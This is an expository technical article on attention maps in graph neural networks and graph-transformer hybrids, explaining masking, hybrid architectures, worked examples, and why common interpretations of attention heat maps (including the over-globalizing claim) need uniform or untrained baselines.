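# Attention maps of graph-transformer hybrids and what they show about learned structure

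## Attention in graph networks, transformers and their hybrids

An attention map is a table, usually shown as a heat map, of the weights that a neural network computes when one part of its input draws on another. In models that work on graphs, the parts are nodes. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that node *i* gives to node *j* when it updates its own representation, and each row sums to 1. Attention maps are common in work on graph transformers, which adapt the transformer (the architecture behind large language models) to molecules, citation networks and other data made up of linked objects. Many graph transformers are hybrids that pass information along the edges of the graph, as older graph neural networks do, and also let every node draw on every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. Maps from hybrids often have heavy weights between distant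 nodes, and some researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned long-range structure. Whether that inference holds depends on how the model computes the weights and on the other routes by which information moves through it.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In Cora, a widely used benchmark, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citations. An adjacency matrix stores the edges of a graph with *n* nodes as an *n* × *n* table *A*, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if an edge joins nodes *i* and *j* and a 0 otherwise. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so changing it reorders the rows and columns of *A* but leaves the graph the same. The hop distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

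A graph neural network gives every node a list of numbers, called its representation, and updates these lists layer by layer. At the start, the list holds the node's own features, such as which words occur in a paper's abstract. Most of these networks use message passing, which Joshi (2025) describes in three steps in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*. First, for each neighbour, a node forms a message from the neighbour's representation and its own. It then combines the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or a mean. Finally, it computes a new representation from the old one and the combined message. All nodes do this at once, with the same learned functions.

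One layer of message passing moves information by one hop, so after *L* layers a node has received information only from nodes up to *L* hops away. In *Representing Long-Range Context for Graph Neural Networks with Global Attention*, Wu, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain that a model needs *K* layers to bring a node information from *K* hops away, but the number of nodes within reach grows exponentially with *K*, which dilutes the relevant signal. This problem is called over-squashing. Deep stacks also tend to make the representations of all nodes alike, which is called over-smoothing. These two problems are the usual reasons for adding attention between all pairs of nodes.

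### One formula for local and global attention

In the simplest graph networks, a fixed rule sets the weight of each neighbour. Graph attention networks (GATs), which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues introduced in *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), learn these weights instead. A survey by Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) places GATs as the middle stage in the history of attention on graphs, after recurrent networks with attention and before graph transformers. The step from GATs to transformers is smaller than this division makes it seem, because the same set of equations describes both.

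Write $h_i$ for the representation of node *i* and $S_i$ for the set of nodes that *i* may draw on. A single attention computation, called a head, works as follows:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in S_i}\exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = h_i + \sum_{j \in S_i}\alpha_{ij}\,W_V h_j .$$

The three matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned, and *d* is the length of the vectors in the dot product. The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the transformed representations of the two nodes point the same way. The softmax in the middle formula turns a node's scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The value vector $W_V h_j$ is what node *j* passes to a node that attends to it, scaled by the attention weight. The separate $h_i$ term in the last formula is the residual connection, which adds the node's old representation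 to the output of the attention step.

In a GAT, $S_i$ contains the neighbours of *i* and *i* itself. In global attention it contains every node of the graph. Nothing else in the equations has to change. To turn global attention into a GAT, add a mask $m_{ij}$ to the scores, equal to 0 if *j* is *i* or one of its neighbours and to minus infinity for every other node:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}+m_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik}+m_{ik})} .$$

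Since exp(−∞) is 0, every non-neighbour drops out of the numerator and denominator, leaving the GAT formula. Conversely, a transformer is a GAT on a graph in which an edge joins every pair of nodes. Veličković and colleagues wrote that their mechanism, in its most general form, lets every node attend to every other and drops all structural information. They used masking to restore the graph structure.

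The equivalence has practical uses. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) runs local and global models on one standard transformer encoder and changes little besides the mask or bias. *An end-to-end attention-based approach for learning on graphs* (2024) likewise builds its model from transformer blocks that take a mask as an extra input.

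The equivalence concerns the set $S_i$, not how a model computes the score. The original GAT concatenates the two transformed representations rather than taking their dot product, multiplies the result by a learned vector, and applies a function that shrinks negative numbers to a fifth of their size. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) points out that masking still works with this method, because masked scores stay masked through that function and the softmax then cancels them. The same paper normalises columns, whereas most others normalise rows, so readers of a published map have to check whether its rows or its columns sum to 1.

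The mask is minus infinity so that non-neighbours get zero weight after the softmax. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that instead multiplies the scores by the adjacency matrix before the softmax. Taken literally, this sets the scores of non-neighbours to 0, which still gives them some weight because exp(0) is 1.

A finite bias is a middle option between a mask and no mask. Graphormer, a graph transformer from 2021, adds to each score a learned number that depends on the length of the shortest path between the two nodes. El and colleagues use a simpler version, the inverse of that length. Every pair can then receive weight, but the bias favors near pairs. If attention in a map from such a model fades with distance, part of the fading comes from the bias.

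A layer normally runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention map. The model concatenates their outputs and mixes them with another learned matrix. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, and a model with four layers of eight heads produces 32 maps for every input graph. A single published heat map is either one of these or some combination of them, often their mean. After the attention step, a small network called the multilayer perceptron transforms each node's representation separately, and attention maps don't show this transformation. Joshi remarks that the perceptron contains significantly more learned parameters than the attention mechanism.

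Global attention alone does not use a graph's edges, so a pure transformer without further aids returns the same output when the graph is rewired. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "bags-of-vertices" models. The usual remedy is to add positional encodings, which are extra numbers computed from the graph and attached to each node's features. One example is the set of probabilities that a random walk is back at its starting node after one, two or more steps. *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer* (Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "positional encodings" for numbers that are similar when two nodes lie close together. It uses "structural encodings" for numbers that are similar when two nodes have similar surroundings, which include the random-walk probabilities. The distinction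 matters for attention maps because two atoms at opposite ends of a molecule can have near-identical structural encodings, and a head that scores similar nodes highly will then assign a large weight between them.

### One row worked by hand

In a graph of four nodes in a line, A–B–C–D, a head might compute the scores 1, 2, 0 and 2 for node A's attention to A, B, C and D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
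| Hop distance from A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| exp(score) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| Weight with the mask (GAT) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight without it (global) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

With the mask, only A and B count, so each weight is the exponential divided by 2.72 + 7.39 = 10.11. Without it, the divisor is the sum of all four exponentials, 18.50. Removing the mask gives C and D some of A's attention, but B still receives 2.72 times as much as A in both rows.

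The mask produces the two zeros in the masked row regardless of the scores. The 0.40 weight on D, three hops away, depends on the scores, but global attention would give distant nodes some weight whatever the scores were. If all four scores were equal, as they might roughly be before training, each weight in the global row would be 0.25, and half of A's weight would be on nodes two or more hops away.

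The sum that A receives also depends on the value vectors, which the weights multiply. If these vectors are single numbers, 2 for A, 1 for B, 5 for C and 0 for D, the global sum is about 0.96. Node C adds 0.27 with a weight of 0.05, nearly as much as A adds with a weight of 0.15, while D adds nothing despite its weight of 0.40.

### Ways of building a hybrid

GraphTrans, the model of Wu and colleagues, is the oldest of the well-known designs. A stack of ordinary message-passing layers first computes a representation for each node, and a standard transformer then takes these representations as input. It uses no positional encodings because the message-passing layers are expected to have already encoded the graph's structure. The model also adds a summary token to the nodes and uses its final representation to make the prediction about the whole graph. A GraphTrans attention map therefore has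 one more row and column than the graph has nodes.

The order of the two parts affects what an entry in the map refers to. In their experiments on chemical compounds with around 30 atoms each, Wu and colleagues used three or four graph layers before four transformer layers. By the time the transformer starts, an atom's representation has absorbed everything within three or four hops, which in a molecule of that size can be a good part of the whole. A large weight on node 8 is a weight on a summary of node 8's surroundings. Wu and colleagues also expect the transformer to have little reason to favour nearby nodes, since the graph layers have taken over that work. (Their published example, with a heavy weight between two nodes five hops apart, comes up again later.)

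Rampášek and colleagues objected to this order. Early message passing, with its over-smoothing and over-squashing, may lose information that no later transformer can restore. Their own framework, GraphGPS, runs both operations in parallel inside every layer, on the same input, and adds the results:

$$X_M = \mathrm{MPNN}(X, E, A), \qquad X_T = \mathrm{GlobalAttn}(X), \qquad X' = \mathrm{MLP}(X_M + X_T).$$

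Here *X* holds the representations of all nodes, *E* the features of the edges, MPNN is a message-passing layer and MLP the multilayer perceptron. Only the message-passing branch receives the edges. The equations leave out the residual connections, which Ahvonen and colleagues write out in full. Each branch has its own residual connection, so the perceptron receives twice the old representation, plus the attention result, plus the message-passing result. An attention map of a GraphGPS layer describes only the attention term and doesn't show how large it is relative to the others. A model can do all its local processing in the message-passing branch while its attention map looks entirely global. From the second layer on, the attention step works on representations that message passing has already blended, much as in GraphTrans.

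GraphGPS has become a common template. *GPS++* (2023), a model for predicting molecular properties, stacks 16 such layers and biases the attention with distances. *SketchGraphNet* (2026), which classifies drawings, replaces the plain sum with a learned gate. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), hybrids with a local and a global branch in every layer have held up well.

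The attention part of the template can be swapped, and *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) compares several versions. One is Performer, which approximates attention with computation that grows linearly with the number of nodes. Such methods save time by never forming the full table of attention weights, so a researcher who wants an attention map from one of them has to compute it separately.

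A third design keeps the two branches apart until the end. In *SGFormer*, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), one branch is a single layer of global attention with one head, the other is a small graph network, and the output is a weighted sum of the two with a preset mixing proportion. The attention layer receives the raw node features after a simple transformation, so an entry in its map refers to the two nodes themselves. Instead of applying a softmax, the layer gives each node a fixed weight of 1 on its own value vector, adds for every node *j* a scaled dot product divided by the number of nodes *N*, and rescales the row to sum to 1. The dot products can be negative, so the entries are not attention weights in the usual sense. The scaling also limits the total size of the added terms in each row to 1/√*N*. On a data set the size of Cora (2,708 nodes), less than 2 per cent of a row can lie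 off the diagonal, so a heat map of the layer would show a bright diagonal line whether or not the model had been trained.

Other hybrids listed by Yuan and colleagues alternate graph layers with transformer layers or put the transformer first, which is usual when it has been pretrained on other data, as with proteins. *Modeling Global and Local Node Contexts for Text Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2020) combined local and global encoders in four ways: in parallel or in sequence, and in each case as whole stacks or layer by layer. It came before GraphTrans, which Rampášek and colleagues credit as the first hybrid.

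### Description, structure recovery and influence

Researchers use attention maps to support claims of quite different strength, and the field's vocabulary makes it easy to move from one claim to another. Veličković and colleagues described their attention scores as indicating the "importance" of one node's features to another node, and hoped that the learned weights would help with interpretation. Yuan and colleagues define an entry of the attention matrix as the influence of one node on another. Both descriptions assume that a weight measures importance or influence, which should be a conclusion drawn from evidence.

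The weakest claim describes only where the weights lie, for example that one head puts most of its weight on nodes more than three hops away and another on the node itself. Supporting it requires only reading the weights correctly and stating clearly which heads and layers the map includes. *Generalized Graph Transformer Variational Autoencoder* (2025) reports a measure of this kind called globality, which is the average distance between nodes that attend to each other, divided by the largest distance in the graph. Globality rises in the early layers and falls in the last. The paper then concludes that the model has learned to represent local and global graph patterns, but the measure does not establish this, because weights spread evenly over all nodes would also give a sizeable average distance.

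Structure recovery is the claim that the attention weights agree with a graph or a set of relations known independently, such as the input edges or the contacts in a folded protein. Testing the claim requires a score for that agreement. El and colleagues, for example, treat weights above a threshold as edges and compare them with the true adjacency matrix using the F1 score, which is high only if most of the recovered edges are real and most of the real edges are recovered. A good match shows that the weights contain information about the structure, but the model may not use that information in its prediction.

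If an attention map shows influence, the model's output should depend on the pairs the map highlights. Testing this requires measuring how the output responds to a change, which neither the map nor a comparison with a known graph can do. *A General Neural Backbone for Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization via Dual Attention* (2026) comes close to such a test, though it doesn't use the attention weights. It represents optimisation problems as graphs of variables and constraints, and compares influence at different distances using gradients, which measure how strongly a result reacts to a tiny change in an input. In the attention model, substantial influence remained at seven hops, the farthest distance measured, where a two-layer graph network had lost it. Part of that gap must come from depth, since two layers of message passing have a short reach whatever they learn, but the comparison still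 measures influence, which an attention map would not.

How closely attention matches a known structure does not necessarily indicate how much it influences the model's output. A head may reproduce the input graph perfectly but have little effect because its value vectors are close to zero. A model may also depend heavily on node pairs that match no documented structure.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output actually depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. As an example of the danger, they describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because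 anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A heat map that matches a chemist's intuition is therefore plausible but not necessarily faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a testable claim about which parts of the input matter more than others. One common test, called erasure, is to remove the parts the map ranks highest and see whether the output changes, then remove the parts it ranks lowest and see whether the output stays the same. They also call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, since any explanation simplifies the model and a counterexample can nearly always be found.

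The reasoning behind erasure assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Softmax attention violates it because the weights in a row share a fixed total. In the four-node example, D has a weight of 0.40 and a value of 0, so it adds nothing to what A receives. But deleting D from the graph redistributes its weight to the other three nodes, which raises A's sum from 0.96 to 1.60. Measuring D's contribution and deleting D therefore give different answers about whether A depends on D.

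## What diagonal and local patterns show

A typical comparison is between the heat map of a GAT, where the weight lies on or near the diagonal, and that of a hybrid, where the weight is spread across the whole matrix. Much of the difference comes from the node numbering, the mask, and the fact that a large graph has far more distant nodes than near ones, rather than from what the two models have learned.

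### Self-weights, bands and blocks

The main diagonal of an attention map shows the weight that each node gives itself. These weights stay on the diagonal however the nodes are numbered, as long as rows and columns use the same order. How bright the diagonal should be depends on the model. With no learned preferences, a node with four neighbours gives itself a weight of 1/5 in a GAT, while a node in global attention over 1,000 nodes gives itself 1/1,000. Even when the diagonal is faint, the residual connection carries each node's own information past the attention step.

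A band beside the diagonal instead appears when neighbouring nodes have adjacent index numbers, which is common. Software that reads a molecule from a text notation usually numbers the atoms in the order they are written, so bonded atoms often get consecutive numbers. Amino acids in a protein are normally numbered along the chain.

A path of six nodes, A–B–C–D–E–F, shows how much the band depends on this. Suppose a GAT gives equal weight to a node and each of its neighbours. With the nodes in path order, its map is:

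| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Now number the same nodes in the order A, C, E, B, D, F:

| | A | C | E | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
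| **A** | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **B** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Node C still gives 0.33 to each of B, itself and D, and no other weight has changed. But the band has disappeared, because all ten cells directly beside the diagonal now hold 0. The weights between neighbours have moved to the upper right and lower left corners, where they could be mistaken for attention between two distant groups.

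The model computes the same thing in both cases. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, writes this property, called permutation equivariance, as

$$A(PZ) = P\,A(Z)\,P^{\top},$$

where *Z* is the whole input (graph, node features and positional encodings), *A*(*Z*) is the attention map the model computes from it, and *P* is a matrix that renumbers the nodes. Renumbering the nodes and then computing the map gives the same table as computing the map and then reordering its rows and columns.

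Laplacian positional encodings, a common ingredient of graph transformers, break equivariance. They are eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, and an eigenvector is equally valid with all its signs flipped. When several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, the solver can also return any of infinitely many equivalent sets. The encodings, and therefore the attention map, can depend on these arbitrary choices. Bismuth tested this on rings of 8 to 24 identical atoms with identical bonds. The atoms in such a ring are interchangeable, so an equivariant model has to give them all the same total attention, but a transformer with Laplacian encodings put 0.999 of its attention on a single atom.

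Square blocks along the diagonal also depend on the ordering. If a researcher sorts the nodes by class or community, each densely linked group forms a square. Sorting is a reasonable way to make clusters visible, but a reader needs to know that it happened. Batching can produce blocks as well. Training software often joins several graphs into one large graph with no edges between the parts, and a map of the whole batch then has one block per graph and zeros everywhere else. *An end-to-end attention-based approach for learning on graphs* stores a separate square mask for each graph in the batch, which avoids these blocks. (Some transformers with a distance bias produce a diagonal too; that case comes up later.)

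### What the mask decides

In a GAT, the attention weight between two different nodes with no edge between them is zero both before and after training. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* points out that the mask is a graph given in advance and is the same for all heads, so averaging the heads preserves these zeros. On Cora, with 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, a GAT map can have at most 13,566 non-zero entries, two for each edge and one for each node. The map has about 7.3 million entries in total, so the mask sets more than 99.8 per cent of them to zero.

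Each added layer extends the model's reach by one hop but doesn't widen the attention maps. On the six-node path, a GAT needs five layers for information from F to reach A. Each of the five maps, like their average, is still zero except at the entries for edges and on the diagonal.

Global attention has the opposite constraint, because its map must have some weight on node pairs that no edge connects, whatever the scores. Sun and colleagues write that GATs cannot capture remote dependencies, while graph transformers can learn higher-order information directly. This is a difference between the architectures, so a heat map from each model before any training would illustrate it just as well.

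### What a GAT learns inside the mask

Training can change only how a GAT divides a node's attention among its neighbours and itself. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) proved that even this is more limited in the original design than it looks.

Their argument starts from the learned vector in the original GAT's score, here called *a*. Splitting *a* into a first half, which meets the attending node *i*, and a second half, which meets the neighbour *j*, gives

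$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(t_i + s_j), \qquad t_i = a_1^{\top} W h_i, \qquad s_j = a_2^{\top} W h_j .$$

LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers to a fifth of their value. It preserves the order of its inputs, as does the softmax that follows, so a neighbour with a larger $s_j$ gets a larger weight, whatever $t_i$ is. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

The attending node affects only how sharp the distribution is, and no value of $t_i$ can reverse the order of the neighbours' weights. Ignoring the self-weight, two neighbours with $s_j$ equal to 1 and 3 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88 when $t_i$ is 0. When $t_i$ is −4, the sums are −3 and −1, LeakyReLU turns them into −0.6 and −0.2, and the weights become 0.40 and 0.60.

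Within one GAT head, if B outranks C for one node that borders both, then B outranks C for every such node. The weight from *i* to *j* is therefore not a reliable measure of how relevant *j* is to *i* in particular. The proof applies to each head separately. Different heads can rank the same neighbours differently, and because the sharpness of a head's attention varies with the attending node, the mean over several heads can rank neighbours differently for different nodes.

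Brody and colleagues removed the restriction in a variant called GATv2, which applies the learned vector after LeakyReLU instead of before it. They compared it with the original GAT on an artificial lookup task. Half of the nodes in each graph carry a letter and a number, and the other half carry only a letter and have to find the number that goes with it. An original GAT with one head could not fit even the training graphs, whatever the number of letters. With eight heads it fitted them but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 with one head reached 100 per cent accuracy on both training and new graphs, with up to 100 letters. Dot-product attention in an ordinary transformer isn't static either, so an original GAT and a hybrid differ in their scoring rule as well as their mask.

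*A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) reports that a trained GAT's weights within a neighbourhood on Cora and Citeseer (another citation network) are almost always close to uniform, especially for nodes with few neighbours. *Heterophily-Aware Graph Attention Network* (2023) also reports that the weights of GAT and GATv2 are very close to those of plain averaging.

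Kim and Oh (2022), in *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood*, used a less direct comparison. They built an ideal distribution that gives all of a node's attention to neighbours with the same label, and measured how far the trained attention was from it. On every citation network they tested, the original GAT's attention was about as far from the ideal as uniform attention was. This result is consistent with the direct comparisons, but it doesn't show on its own that the weights are uniform, because two distributions can be equally far from a third without being alike.

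A concentration score needs similar care. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (2026) reports the Gini coefficient of first-layer weights, which is 0 if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if a few weights make up nearly all of the total. GAT, GATv2 and four variants of a new method all scored between 0.34 and 0.40 on Cora. On Wisconsin, a network of web pages in which neighbours mostly belong to different classes, GAT and GATv2 scored about 0.52 to 0.54. But if the coefficient is calculated over all edges together, as the description suggests, uniform attention does not score 0 when nodes have different numbers of neighbours. For example, if one node has one neighbour, another has nine, and each also attends to itself, uniform attention gives two weights of 0.5 and ten of 0.1, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.33. The scores on Cora may therefore mostly reflect differences in the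 number of neighbours.

Learned weights can improve performance. On protein interaction graphs, Veličković and colleagues' network reached an F1 score of 0.973 with learned weights and 0.934 when trained with constant attention. On citation networks, however, a GAT heat map looks much like the adjacency matrix with a diagonal added and each row scaled to sum to 1.

### Weight per hop distance

Since the picture depends on how the nodes are numbered, a better summary groups the weights by hop distance. For node *i*, let $n_k(i)$ be the number of nodes exactly *k* hops away, and let $a_k(i)$ be the total attention that *i* gives them. Renumbering the nodes changes neither value. Averaging $a_k(i)$ over all nodes gives a profile of attention by distance. Nodes with no path to *i* have no hop distance and need their own category.

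The profile means little without a baseline. If attention is uniform, each of the *n* nodes gets 1/*n*, and the $n_k(i)$ nodes at distance *k* from node *i* together get $n_k(i)/n$. In most graphs this baseline is very uneven across distances. Consider a node in a connected graph of 1,000 nodes that has 4 neighbours and 12 nodes at two hops. The last column of the table shows the case where each neighbour gets 50 times the weight of any other node.

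| Distance | Nodes | Uniform attention | Neighbours weighted 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (itself) | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 hop | 4 | 0.4% | 16.7% |
| 2 hops | 12 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 or more hops | 983 | 98.3% | 82.2% |

A model that attends equally to all nodes puts 98.3 per cent of this node's attention beyond two hops. A model that gives each neighbour 50 times the weight of any other node still puts 82 per cent there. A heat map of either model would look global, and "most attention goes to distant nodes" would be true of both. For the four neighbours to receive half of the total, each would need 249 times the weight of any other node, which requires an attention score about 5.5 higher.

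Dividing the observed share by the uniform share removes the effect of the node counts:

$$\text{enrichment at distance } k = \frac{a_k(i)}{n_k(i)/n}.$$

A value of 1 means no preference. In the last column of the table, enrichment is about 42 for the neighbours and 0.84 beyond two hops, so the ratio reveals the local preference that the raw percentages hide. (A profile by hop distance for a hybrid of GAT and Performer comes up later.)

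The baseline matters on small graphs too. For each head of several models trained on molecules, Bismuth recorded the largest share of attention that any atom sends beyond one hop, and the median was at least 0.91. Uniform attention can also give 0.91 in a molecule of 23 atoms, about the average size in one of the data sets, because an atom at the end of a chain has one neighbour and would send 21/23 of its attention beyond one hop. The figure would therefore be weak evidence that the models had learned long-range structure, and Bismuth uses it only to show that locality does not restrict them.

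### The over-globalizing claim

The baseline also bears on an influential claim about graph transformers. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less is More* that global attention focuses too much on distant nodes, although nearby nodes hold most of the useful information. They call this the over-globalizing problem. Later papers treat it as established. *DAM-GT* (2025) describes it as theoretically proved, and *Exploring the Global-to-Local Attention Scheme in Graph Transformers* (2025) presents a model designed partly to correct it.

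The main empirical evidence is a measure called Attn-*k*, the average over all nodes *u* of the attention that *u* gives to its whole *k*-hop neighbourhood:

$$\text{Attn-}k = \mathbb{E}_{u}\sum_{v \in N^k(u)} \alpha_{uv}.$$

This is the profile $a_k$ without a baseline. Xing and colleagues computed it for a plain transformer and for NodeFormer, a more elaborate graph transformer, on five data sets. They averaged over heads and plotted the first layer, and they reported that later layers follow a similar trend. Most of the attention went to distant nodes on every data set, whether or not neighbours tended to share a label, which they found surprising.

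Uniform attention would produce the same result. A node in Cora has four neighbours on average, which would together receive 0.15 per cent of its attention. Even if the node favoured each neighbour 50 to 1 over each other node, they would receive only about 7 per cent. The choice of layer probably strengthens the effect, because Shirzad, Velingker and colleagues (2024) found in *Even Sparser Graph Transformers* that attention is smoother in the first layer than in later ones. The curves are therefore compatible with attention that favours distant nodes, has no preference, or even favours neighbours, and only the first fits the description of a model that overly focuses on distant nodes.

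Xing and colleagues also measured how well attention picks out nodes of the same class. Their attention signal-to-noise ratio (Attn-SNR) compares the total weight between nodes with the same label to the total weight between nodes with different labels, in decibels:

$$\text{Attn-SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{y_u = y_v}\alpha_{uv}}{\sum_{y_u \neq y_v}\alpha_{uv}}.$$

They reported it for three models, including the plain transformer with the attention between same-label nodes doubled. The last row below, which they did not report, gives the value for uniform attention assuming equal class sizes, with seven classes in Cora and six in CiteSeer.

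| | Attn-SNR, Cora | Accuracy, Cora | Attn-SNR, CiteSeer | Accuracy, CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | −6.97 | 55.18% | −7.19 | 50.72% |
| NodeFormer | 0.43 | 80.20% | −5.09 | 71.50% |
| Plain transformer, same-label attention doubled | 12.05 | 82.12% | 8.72 | 61.80% |
| Uniform attention, equal classes | −7.78 | | −6.99 | |

The plain transformer is close to the uniform value on both data sets. If Cora's seven classes were equal in size, uniform attention would put 1/7 of the weight on same-label nodes and 6/7 on the rest, giving a value of 10 log₁₀(1/6) = −7.78. The classes are unequal, which raises the uniform value and brings it closer to the measured −6.97. On CiteSeer, the transformer does slightly worse than uniform attention. The plain transformer therefore seems to have hardly learned to select nodes, which is a different problem from selecting distant ones.

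The jump from 55 to 82 per cent on Cora in the doubling experiment is hard to interpret, because the doubling uses the labels that the model has to predict. If it covered the test nodes, as the definition over all pairs implies, the model received information about the answers. The ratio on Cora also rose by 19 decibels, a factor of about 80, while doubling the same-label weights after the softmax would add only 3 decibels. The doubling must therefore have acted on the scores before the softmax, or altered what the model learned in training, or both.

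The experiment doesn't test distance either. Xing and colleagues reason that raising the weights between same-label nodes makes attention more local, because such nodes are more likely to be nearby. But if Cora's seven classes were equal in size, each node would share its label with about 386 others, and only three or four of those would be neighbours. Around 99 per cent of the pairs that gained weight have no edge between them. If anything, the improvement on Cora suggests that attention to distant nodes can help when they belong to the right class.

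Higher ratios don't always go with higher accuracy either. On CiteSeer, NodeFormer has a ratio of −5.09 and an accuracy of 71.50 per cent, while the doubled transformer has a ratio of 8.72 but only 61.80 per cent accuracy.

The theoretical part of the argument concerns what happens as a node's reach grows. Let *C* be the share of reachable nodes that have the same label as the attending node, and let *r* be the average of the exponentiated scores for same-label nodes divided by the average for the others. The share of attention on nodes with different labels is then

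$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{C}{1-C}\,r}.$$

In a graph where neighbouring nodes tend to share labels, *C* falls towards one over the number of classes as the reach grows, so the wrong-label share rises if *r* stays fixed. Xing and colleagues treat *r* as a constant of the trained model and use the wrong-label share to bound how much the attention step changes the node representations. The result establishes that selection is harder for global attention than for local attention, but whether trained models fail at it depends on *r*. With *C* at 1/7, the wrong-label share is 86 per cent if *r* is 1 and 11 per cent if *r* is 50.

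Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the training signal matters more than how far attention can reach. Plain global attention reached 54.86 per cent on Cora when trained alone. The same module, still able to attend to every node, reached 83.82 per cent when trained jointly with a small graph network, with each model learning from the other's predictions on unlabelled nodes. Xing and colleagues' method, which computes attention within and between clusters, reached 68.72 per cent alone and 85.28 per cent with joint training. Restricting the reach therefore added about 14 points when the attention module trained alone, but only about 1.5 points with joint training.

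Their proposed model also has a much higher Attn-SNR than the plain transformer, but the two values have different baselines because they used only the weights within clusters for their own model. They tried between 80 and 144 clusters on Cora, or roughly 19 to 34 nodes per cluster, and nearby nodes in Cora usually share a label. If 80 per cent of the nodes in a cluster shared a label, uniform attention within it would already score about +6.

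### Globality

The globality measure in *Generalized Graph Transformer Variational Autoencoder* handles node counts differently. For a given head and layer, let $\bar\alpha(d)$ be the *mean* weight over all pairs of nodes at distance *d*. Globality is

$$\frac{\sum_d d\,\bar\alpha(d)}{\sum_d \bar\alpha(d)},$$

and the normalised version divides this by the largest distance in the graph. Because $\bar\alpha(d)$ is a mean per pair, the thousands of distant nodes no longer swamp the few near ones, which is an improvement on Attn-*k*. The drawback is that every distance counts equally, however rare it is. If only one pair of nodes is as far apart as the graph allows, the weights between those two have as much effect on the result as the weights between all neighbours together.

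If every attention weight is 1/*n*, then $\bar\alpha(d)$ is the same at every distance, and globality is the average of the possible distances, which is about half of the maximum. This uniform baseline therefore has a normalised globality of about 0.5.

The paper reports no such baseline, which affects how it interprets its results on Cora. In the first of four layers, attention was almost the same at all distances. The paper describes this as starting with a global view, but we would expect the same pattern from a layer that has learned nothing about distance. The paper also treats weight on nodes more than ten hops away as a sign that the model captures global structure, though the softmax guarantees some weight there. Its descriptions of the heat maps are also inconsistent. According to the caption, early layers focus on local neighbourhoods and deeper layers on global structure, but according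 to the text, the first layer is uniform and local focus emerges in the third. Globality rises and falls across layers, which does show that the layers differ. Whether a layer favours near or distant nodes depends on whether its globality is above or below one half.

### Comparison with an untrained model

Uniform attention is a baseline for a model with no built-in bias, but a real model can be biased before training. A distance bias like the inverse path length in El and colleagues' models gives more weight to nearby nodes from the start. In a hybrid such as GraphTrans, even untrained message-passing layers blend each node with its surroundings, so neighbours enter the attention step with similar representations and tend to receive similar weights. The map can then show patches that follow the graph before any training.

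Some scoring rules add a bright diagonal. If a model uses the same random matrix for the attending and the attended node, the expected score of a pair is proportional to the dot product of their original representations. When all representations have equal length, each node's expected score is highest with itself, followed by the nodes most similar to it. With two independent random matrices, as in the standard transformer, the expected score is zero for every pair.

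To check whether a pattern in an attention map depends on training, one can recompute the map with freshly initialised parameters, keeping the architecture, graph and node order the same, and repeat this with several random seeds. If the pattern also appears in the untrained maps, it can be explained without learning.

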